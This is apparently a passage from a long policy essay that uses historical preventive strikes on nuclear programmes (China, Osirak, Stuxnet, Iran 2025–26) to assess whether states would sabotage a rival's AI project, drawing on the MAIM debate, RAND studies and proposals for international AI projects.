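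Three features were associated with attacks on a rival's nuclear programme: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly authoritarian government in the target, and foreign policies that were far apart. The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would produce a result this strong only about once in 200 times, but the margin of error puts the estimate anywhere from roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In 2020, other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same estimate. This rules out a calculation error, but not a mistake in choosing or classifying the cases.

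More surprisingly, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states. In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. This fits the rule if the loss they fear outweighs almost any consequence of attacking. For example, an Israeli prime minister who expects a second Holocaust will give little weight to a hostile vote at the United Nations.

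But individual decisions suggest that the likely consequences of an attack do matter. Fuhrmann's later historical survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials expected the world to condemn them. In 2007 President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request that the US bomb a Syrian reactor. He thought the air force could destroy it easily, but feared "severe blowback". Because attacks are so rare, a statistical test could easily miss a real effect, so the leaders' own reasons are probably better evidence.

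In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied the theory to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They judged an attack less likely than media coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. No attack came for thirteen years. When Israel attacked in June 2025, it had exchanged direct strikes with Iran twice in the previous year. The theory therefore seems to have identified the right condition, but nobody could have used it in 2012 to predict when that condition would be met.

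### China, 1961–64

President John F. Kennedy worried that a Chinese bomb would make an ideologically fervent government more aggressive. According to Fuhrmann, his administration's options included striking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

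Other American officials thought the danger was smaller. A State Department study argued that a few Chinese bombs would do little to change a balance of power that heavily favoured the United States. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

By then the programme was almost certain to succeed, so doubts about its success cannot explain why the Americans held back. They did so because the military toll of an attack looked high and many of them had come to think a Chinese bomb would be tolerable. They were probably right about the bomb. China did not start using it to bully its neighbours, and in 1972 President Richard Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations.

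### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. International inspectors were monitoring the reactor, but Israel did not trust Iraq to keep it peaceful. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost.

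Supporters of the raid point out that it destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that Israel also benefited because France refused to help Iraq's programme afterwards. Iraq also lost the chance to make plutonium in the reactor and had to try enriching uranium, which was slower and harder.

Critics reply that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. The new programme was badly inefficient, but Iraq pursued it with far more money and determination. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991. American bombers then missed some of its facilities because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

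The disagreement is mostly about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The raid took away his easiest route to a bomb if he had already decided to build one, but it may have persuaded him to build one if he was undecided. It probably delayed the earliest date at which Iraq could have had a bomb and also made Iraq more likely to try. In terms of the rule, the share of the loss averted could therefore be zero or negative, even though the bombs hit their target.

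In a second study, published in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether such attacks work. According to the summary by Carpenter and Grufman (2011) in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, attacks worked better in peacetime than in wartime, and best when a programme was at its earliest stage. At that stage, attacks are also hardest to justify in law, and the attacker knows least about whether the programme would ever have produced a bomb.

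### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Stuxnet took over the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges, made them spin too fast and then too slowly, and hid this by sending normal readings to the operators.

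Stuxnet probably broke many of the 1,000 or so centrifuges that Iran replaced in late 2009 and early 2010, out of roughly 9,000 at the plant. American officials later said it delayed the programme by a year and a half or more. Outside analysts were more doubtful, because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout.

Even a short delay may have been worthwhile, because the operation killed nobody and did not start a war. Secrecy made this possible, since Iran's leaders could not be sure who was responsible and faced less public pressure to respond. But the worm also spread to computers in many other countries, where anyone could study it. Iran invested heavily in its own hackers, and American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Sabotaging an AI project could likewise be less dangerous than attacking it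 openly but still provoke retaliation.

### Iran since 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The war lasted twelve days. Before the war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). The attacks therefore added about six months to the estimate.

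That figure understates the physical damage. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reports that the strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges. They also destroyed its only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. But Iran had nearly 4,000 idle centrifuges, some of which may be usable. More importantly, it still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. A country with that much material can make a bomb without rebuilding most of its industry.

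The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two months into this second war, the American estimate had not changed. One reason is that American forces mostly hit conventional military targets. Some analysts cited in The Straits Times said another reason may be that few major nuclear targets remained that anyone could safely destroy. The estimate may be too short, because Israel has killed 11 to 20 nuclear scientists and nobody knows how much expertise was lost.

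Iran's retaliation grew, much as the rule's critics would expect. In June 2025 it answered the American strikes with a limited missile attack on a base in Qatar. In 2026 it choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) quotes the secretary-general of the Gulf states' regional council as saying that Iran also fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at those states. By late November the war had killed 23 American service members. Most of the harm fell on countries other than the attackers, which may be why the attackers underestimated it.

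The war has also made false alarms more likely. Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected. The agency believes that much of the uranium enriched to 60% is in tunnels at Isfahan. But two Western officials quoted in Khaleej Times said intelligence reports indicated that a "significant portion" was probably inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reports that on 26 November Trump named Pickaxe Mountain as the first target if he resumed bombing, while admitting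 that nobody had seen real activity there.

Reports also conflict on whether Iran is rebuilding. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* (2026) reported in March that Iran was clearing debris and restoring damaged sites, and that hardliners were openly calling for a bomb. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran may be working at sites that inspectors cannot see, or it may be doing very little.

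One senior European official, quoted in Khaleej Times, said the campaign had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it". The same argument is made about the attack on Osirak, and it is too early to settle it for Iran. The American estimate covers only how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and the war may have made that decision considerably more likely. However, Iran has still not built a bomb eighteen months after the first attack.

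Trump has meanwhile put off a decision on new strikes until 2027, saying "We've got time", according to Gulf News' *Will US strike Iran again?* (2026). A naval blockade continues to hurt Iran's economy, and American planners are studying how Iran might retaliate against Gulf oil and gas. Waiting makes sense if spy agencies would notice Iran moving its uranium, but it is much riskier if Iran has already moved it.

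International condemnation was a weak deterrent throughout. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA complained that the agency's governing bodies had passed nearly ten resolutions after the Osirak raid but had met much larger attacks on Iran with "deadly silence" (Mehr News, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). He was not a neutral judge, but the contrast supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding.

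### How often states go through with it

The table counts each pair of attacker and target once. It uses the cases in Fuhrmann's historical survey, including those where the target already had nuclear weapons, and adds the attacks on Iran since 2025.

| What happened | Attacker and target | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked outside a continuing war | Israel on Iraq (1981), Syria (2007) and Iran (2025) | 3 |
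| Attacked during a war or its aftermath | Britain and its allies on Germany (1942–44); Iran on Iraq (1980); Iraq on Iran (from 1984); the United States on Iraq (1991, 1993 and 1998); Iraq on Israel (1991); the United States on Iran (2025) | 6 |
| Seriously considered it but did not attack | The United States on the Soviet Union (1950s), China (early 1960s) and North Korea (1994); Egypt on Israel (1967); the Soviet Union on China (1969) and South Africa (1970s); Libya on Israel (1981); India on Pakistan (1982–87); Pakistan on India (1984); South Korea on North Korea (1991) | 10 |

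States attacked in 9 of the 19 pairs (47%). Excluding wartime attacks, the figure is 3 of 13 (23%), and Israel was the attacker all three times. A government already at war has little more to lose by bombing one more target, so the lower figure is a better guide to what a state at peace would do. Even that may be too high, because historians learn of every air raid but not of every plan that was rejected. The table also leaves out the many nuclear programmes that no foreign state seriously considered attacking.

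Only Iraq attacked the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. In 1991, during a war it was losing, it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, but they missed.

States that considered an attack often looked for a partner, and the partner usually refused. Iran turned down Israel in 1977, the United States turned down a Soviet proposal to attack South Africa's programme, and Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest when Libya wanted to attack Israel's reactor at Dimona. Khrushchev also declined in 1963, as did Bush in 2007. The United States joined Israel against Iran in 2025, but only after Israel had been bombing for nine days and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence.

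## Whether a rival state would sabotage an AI project

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would treat a rival's superintelligence project much as they have treated some nuclear programmes. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI work at Meta. They argued that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They thought the great powers already deter one another because each can foresee this, and they called the situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

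The name MAIM alludes to *mutual assured destruction*, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. MAIM relies on attacking first rather than retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

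Rivals would escalate gradually, from spying to secret sabotage and open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, they could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The early steps would give the other side a chance to back down.

The prediction depends on five premises. A rival must be able to see the bid, and both sides must roughly agree on what counts as one. The rival must have some way to disable the project, and must be willing to risk a war. Finally, the state making the bid must expect all this, because the threat can only deter a state that believes it.

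### Seeing the bid

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a rival could easily miss a real bid for superintelligence or see one that didn't exist. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits.

Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to detect, so a state could underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A state could also overestimate a rival, for example if American analysts saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and concluded that it was racing to superintelligence. Fear makes either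 mistake more dangerous, because a state that expects to be attacked as it nears superintelligence has a reason to attack first.

Arnold thinks China may find spying easier than the United States does, because American AI companies have poor security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. This slightly supports the prediction of sabotage, since most people in this debate expect China to be the saboteur. But even good access may not be enough to judge a project's progress. METR's staff could not measure Anthropic's progress precisely from the inside, and a spy with the same documents would presumably be just as unsure.

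Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They want states to inspect one another's data centres and verify where chips are. Under the original proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can get them only if the threat already works.

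Ordinary spying could help a state begin to detect a rival's bid for AI dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja are surely right that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy. But if states still have to build the means of detecting such a bid, it is hard to argue that they are already deterring one.

### Agreeing on what counts

The main red line that Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI. Thousands of copies of a model might design their successors, which would then design their own. Hendrycks thinks this would probably take months, which would give rivals time to detect and disrupt it.

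Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch. Abecassis adds that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Models also improve after their initial training, in ways that even their developers cannot fully predict. If a recursion took days or weeks instead of months, rivals who waited for it might have no time to respond.

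The events of 2026 support this objection. A Chinese analyst who read OpenAI's report on its own research and METR's report on Anthropic could reasonably conclude either that recursive self-improvement had begun or that it was years away.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. States could clarify their limits through regular talks, and if talks failed, a state could use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

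This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has defined superintelligence exactly, but it is less convincing about what happens inside a company. Everyone would know if the power grid failed, even if they disagreed about how to respond, but a rival may not know whether a company has handed its research over to AI.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Those activities are much easier to see. But AI companies have been doing both for years, so a state that adopted this line now would have to attack projects it has so far tolerated.

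### Disabling the project

A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. If saboteurs corrupt a model during training, its developers can restore an earlier saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet missed most of Iran's centrifuges, and he thinks operators could halt a similar attack on AI chips by switching off the power. In the strategy exercises he had seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

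An open attack would have to be enormous. Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways that affect whether an attack is worthwhile.

| | Nuclear programme | AI project | Effect on the case for attacking |
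|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A few specialised plants | Many data centres, which often serve ordinary customers too | Weaker, because more targets must fail and more bystanders suffer |
| What survives | Hidden uranium, which nobody can copy | Copies of the model, and methods that staff remember | Weaker, because the project can restart elsewhere |
| Owner | Usually the state | Usually a company | Weaker, because the state may not be making a bid at all |
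| Threshold | Highly enriched uranium or a bomb test | None that states agree on | Unclear, because a state may attack too late or by mistake |
| Theft | Spies can steal designs, but hardly a factory | Spies can steal the finished model | Weaker, because a rival can catch up without destroying anything |

Private ownership also complicates a peaceful settlement. If China demanded a slowdown, the US government would have to impose it on companies that had promised their investors the opposite. Abecassis suggests that officials might let the companies continue anyway, for fear that the country would lose its chance of winning if they interfered.

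Even so, a delay could be valuable to the saboteur. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than on how good either is. If an American company were nine months ahead of its Chinese competitors, sabotage that delayed it by six months would cut its lead to three. Stealing the model could remove most of the lead without damaging anything, which is why the same reply counts theft as a form of sabotage.

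Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft draws less attention than an attack and gives the thief a model it can use, so a worried state would probably try theft first.

### Risking a war

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). States have almost never attacked the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb, which supports their view.

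Cyberattacks would also be risky. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines deter people. If that threat is an effective deterrent, it gives China a strong reason not to launch cyberattacks on American data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change once officials understand what superintelligence could do. They add that people in 1930 would have found it bizarre that great powers might one day keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other's cities. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

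Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack either. They think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war, even if no one decided to attack an AI project.

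A state's willingness to take this risk depends partly on whether it thinks its nuclear weapons will still protect it. Fearon, whose model explains why declining states attack, contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If China's leaders agree, they can more easily tolerate an American lead. But they might attack if they feared losing their deterrent, even if that fear was mistaken.

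Russia may be more dangerous in this respect than China, which can at least hope to win the AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Expecting to be sabotaged

Even a credible threat might not persuade a state to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), points out that a state that halts its project loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose in a successful attack. It might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

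Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and sabotage would stop the project 90% of the time.

- If the state gives up, it gets 0.
- If it continues, it can expect 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so it continues.
- If the saboteur would also do 10 worth of damage to other things whenever it stopped the project, the state can expect 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, so it gives up.

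Abecassis distinguishes *deterrence by denial*, which threatens to make a project fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens further harm. He doubts that sabotage could stop a state from getting superintelligence reliably enough to deter the state from trying. A saboteur would therefore have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to a wider war.

Deterrence is harder when the stakes are higher. If superintelligence were worth 1,000 in the example, the punishment would have to exceed 105 to deter the leading state. So if states believe superintelligence means world domination, the rival has a stronger reason to attack, but the leading state is also harder to deter.

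Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would have other drawbacks. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Ignoring repeated warnings would also show its rivals that it was hostile. In the example, continuing would no longer be worthwhile if the project's cost rose from 5 to more than 10, unless the protection made sabotage less likely to work. They add that even if the threat did not stop the project, it could be useful by pushing developers away from the most dangerous methods.

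The threat of sabotage does not seem to have deterred American leaders so far. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In September 2026 Trump wrote of the AI race, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." He would probably not advertise a lead if he feared it would provoke sabotage.

Chinese leaders do not seem close to attacking a rival's AI project. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect to be at a profound disadvantage soon. They care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model, and they think models that anyone can download will win China influence abroad. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

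Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably defend their long-term prediction by saying that their red line is untested, because no company has handed all its research over to AI. But fear of sabotage does not yet seem to be restraining anyone.

### What would tempt leaders to attack

RAND has also studied when a state might use force over AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

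Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in the RAND study:

1. how the balance of power is expected to shift
2. how well different preventive measures would work
3. what those measures would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

A rival state is most likely to attack an AI project if its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, other countries have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

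These conditions create a dilemma for people who warn about superintelligence. Clark notes that informing policymakers about powerful AI seems obviously right, but that leaders who fully believe in it are the most likely to attack. Rendall and colleagues write that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but may also ignore the danger of losing control of it.

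The finding about monopolies implies that if an American company built AGI first, the US government might attack a Chinese project that was a few months behind, the reverse of the usual scenario in which China sabotages an American project. One likely reason for such an attack is that the country with AGI would have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation, while a country without it would be attacking an opponent that was about to become much stronger.

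Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, partly to slow China's progress in AI. These controls are milder than sabotage, but they are the clearest case so far of one state trying to hold back another's AI development, and the state doing so is the one in the lead. They carry much less risk of war than an attack would, which may be why the American government was willing to use them openly.

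RAND's researchers and proponents of MAIM disagree about how to protect data centres. Clark quotes RAND's advice to disperse, harden and duplicate them, so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, however fast AI progresses. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since a fortified and secret project looks like a bid for dominance.

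Protection that was in place before a crisis would probably discourage an attack. A rival that saw it being built might attack while it still could, as states have sometimes done with nuclear facilities. Mazarr would combine protection with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A state that doubts such a promise might be more reassured by a share of control over the project.

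### Whether falling behind raises the motive

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. It compared Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, so it does not measure the overall gap between the two countries.

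A shortage of computing power makes theft less useful. Suppose Chinese spies stole a model, and Colossus 2 in the United States could run a million copies of it. Horinger in China could run only about 70,000. If the copies were doing AI research, the American project would soon pull ahead again. China would then have more reason to damage American data centres or interrupt the supply of chips. It would also have less to lose if the United States attacked its data centres in return.

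In Fearon's model, however, a state attacks because it expects to become much weaker, not because it is already weak. China has tolerated a much stronger American nuclear arsenal for sixty years. Its leaders may worry less about a large but stable gap in computing power than about a small one that they expect to grow quickly and give the United States a military advantage they cannot offset.

The gap could also make Chinese leaders less worried if it encourages them to compete in other ways. A government betting on cheap, widely used models does not need the largest data centre. The Horinger figure therefore strengthens the motive for sabotage mainly if they come to believe that computing power will decide who gets superintelligence and that superintelligence will decide everything else. Mazarr's account suggests that they do not believe this yet.

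### The attacks on Amazon

A state has already attacked commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" (Fortune, 2026) and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain.

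Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that serve Amazon's customers in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. Uptime Institute, which advises on data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage.

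The strikes do not appear to have been aimed at AI development. The sites ran ordinary services such as banking, payments and food delivery, and nobody has reported that a company was training a frontier model there. The US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, so Iran may have hoped to interfere with American operations. Even then, it would have been attacking a tool its enemy was using in a war, rather than trying to prevent the development of more powerful AI.

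The attack shows that drones can disable a large data centre, and that a government will attack a private company's computers if it is already at war with that company's country. Both points support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that AI projects are physically vulnerable. They are weaker evidence that China would attack a data centre in Tennessee in peacetime. Iran was already under attack by the United States and had little to lose by hitting an American company in a neighbouring state, whereas China would be starting a war with a nuclear power.

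## Whether an international project would be left alone

A state that would attack a rival's AI project might tolerate one in which it had a share. People who propose an international project often count this among its advantages. But a project can be international in four different senses:

- *Ownership*: investors or governments in many countries hold shares in it.
- *Governance*: several countries decide what it may build and release.
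- *Benefit*: people in many countries use its products or receive some of its profits.
- *Effect*: it changes the lives of people in many countries, whether or not they want it to.

Anthropic was international in some of these senses in June 2026. Its model Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, and state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar held shares in the company. Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries test an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Dominican Republic Post. But the US commerce secretary could shut out every foreigner with one letter, because the company's governance was entirely American.

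### Why sharing might protect a project

A state with a share in a project has less to fear from its success. It will get some of the technology and the profits, and it may be able to block the uses it fears most. It can inspect the project, which makes a false alarm less likely. If it attacked, it would destroy its own investment and perhaps data centres on its own territory.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares three ways Western countries could build AGI and ranks a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies as the most peaceful, a private project second and an American government project last. An adversary may fear that one leader will secretly order a surprise attack using advanced AI, but in a partnership that leader would have to win over allies and companies, which would be hard to do in secret. A joint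 project would also have to tell its members when a training run was due and how much computing it would use, and they could pass some of this on to reassure an adversary. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield ranks the same partnership last for feasibility.

Inspection could also backfire. A state that can see inside a project will know sooner if the project is about to succeed, and an attack may look most worthwhile then. Inspection helps most when the project is less dangerous than outsiders suppose.

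### One project under three owners

The rule from the nuclear cases for when an attack is worthwhile can show how much ownership matters if everything else stays the same. In the earlier example of a project with a 0.8 chance of success, the expected benefit of attacking was 0.16 times the loss the foreign state feared, and the downside was 10. The state therefore attacks if the feared loss is above 62.5.

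As before, a state attacks if it fears a loss of 100 from a rival government's project. If it instead belongs to a joint project and membership cuts its loss to 30, the benefit of attacking is only 4.8, so it does not attack.

A private foreign company is harder to judge. Suppose the state would lose 40 if the company stayed private, since the company would mainly want to sell things to the state, but 100 if the company's home government took it over. If the chance of a takeover is *q*, the expected loss is 40 + 60*q* and the benefit of attacking is 6.4 + 9.6*q*. The state attacks if it thinks a takeover is more than 37.5% likely.

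| Owner | Loss the state fears | Expected benefit of attacking | Decision at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival government | 100 | 16 | Attack |
| Several states, including this one | 30 | 4.8 | Hold back |
| Foreign company with a 20% chance of a takeover | 52 | 8.3 | Hold back |
| Foreign company with a 60% chance of a takeover | 76 | 12.2 | Attack |

Aschenbrenner forecasts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. If Chinese officials were certain that he was right, they would have as much reason to attack a leading American company now as to attack a government project.

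Doubts about the host country can also undo the protection that membership gives. If the host might seize the joint project and raise a member's loss from 30 back to 100, the benefit of attacking is 4.8 + 11.2*q*, where *q* is now the chance of that seizure. The member attacks if it puts the chance above about 46%. The loss of 30 is also an assumption. A state with a board seat but no power to stop anything might fear a loss of 90, and would then attack.

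### What more members would cost

Every member with a veto is another government that can stop the project. Suppose nine governments each independently have a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

Majority voting would avoid this, but the other members could then outvote the United States, which would probably refuse to join on those terms. Belfield therefore expects the United States would make the decisions, while its partners could object or leave. That would keep the project moving but weaken the claim that allies could restrain an American president.

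More members also mean more people who could leak. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime atomic bomb project. Several of the other spies were American, so keeping foreigners out would not have kept the secret. But a leak may make an attack less likely, since a rival that can steal the technology has less reason to sabotage the project.

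States outside the project may see it as an alliance against them. By pooling chips, money and researchers, the members might raise the project's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. For an excluded state that still fears a loss of 100, this would raise the benefit of attacking from 16 to 18. But attacking would make enemies of several countries at once, and if that raised the downside to 20, the state would not attack.

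Forethought also expects outsiders to have less leverage over a group of governments than over one. The group would have more military power, could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips and would leave fewer potential enemies outside. But Forethought thinks a project that looked likely to become a world government could drive excluded states to steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb data centres. Forethought therefore proposes offering these states large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

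Members might come to fear the project too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A government that joined to avoid being dominated by a rival might then worry about being dominated by the project's managers.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposal to a report that a State Department committee completed that March. Under the report's plan, a United Nations agency would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. It would spread the plants across several countries so that no single state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

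Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and punish violators swiftly, possibly with an atomic attack. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would keep their bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw after giving up very little.

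A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every state destroy its atomic bombs within three months and that the veto remain. Only the United States had any. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice vetoed it.

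The Baruch Plan would have given the Soviet Union a share in the governance and the benefits, but it still preferred to build its own bomb. The vote of ten to none, with two abstentions, suggests how often it could have expected to lose without a veto. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar lesson for AI from Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

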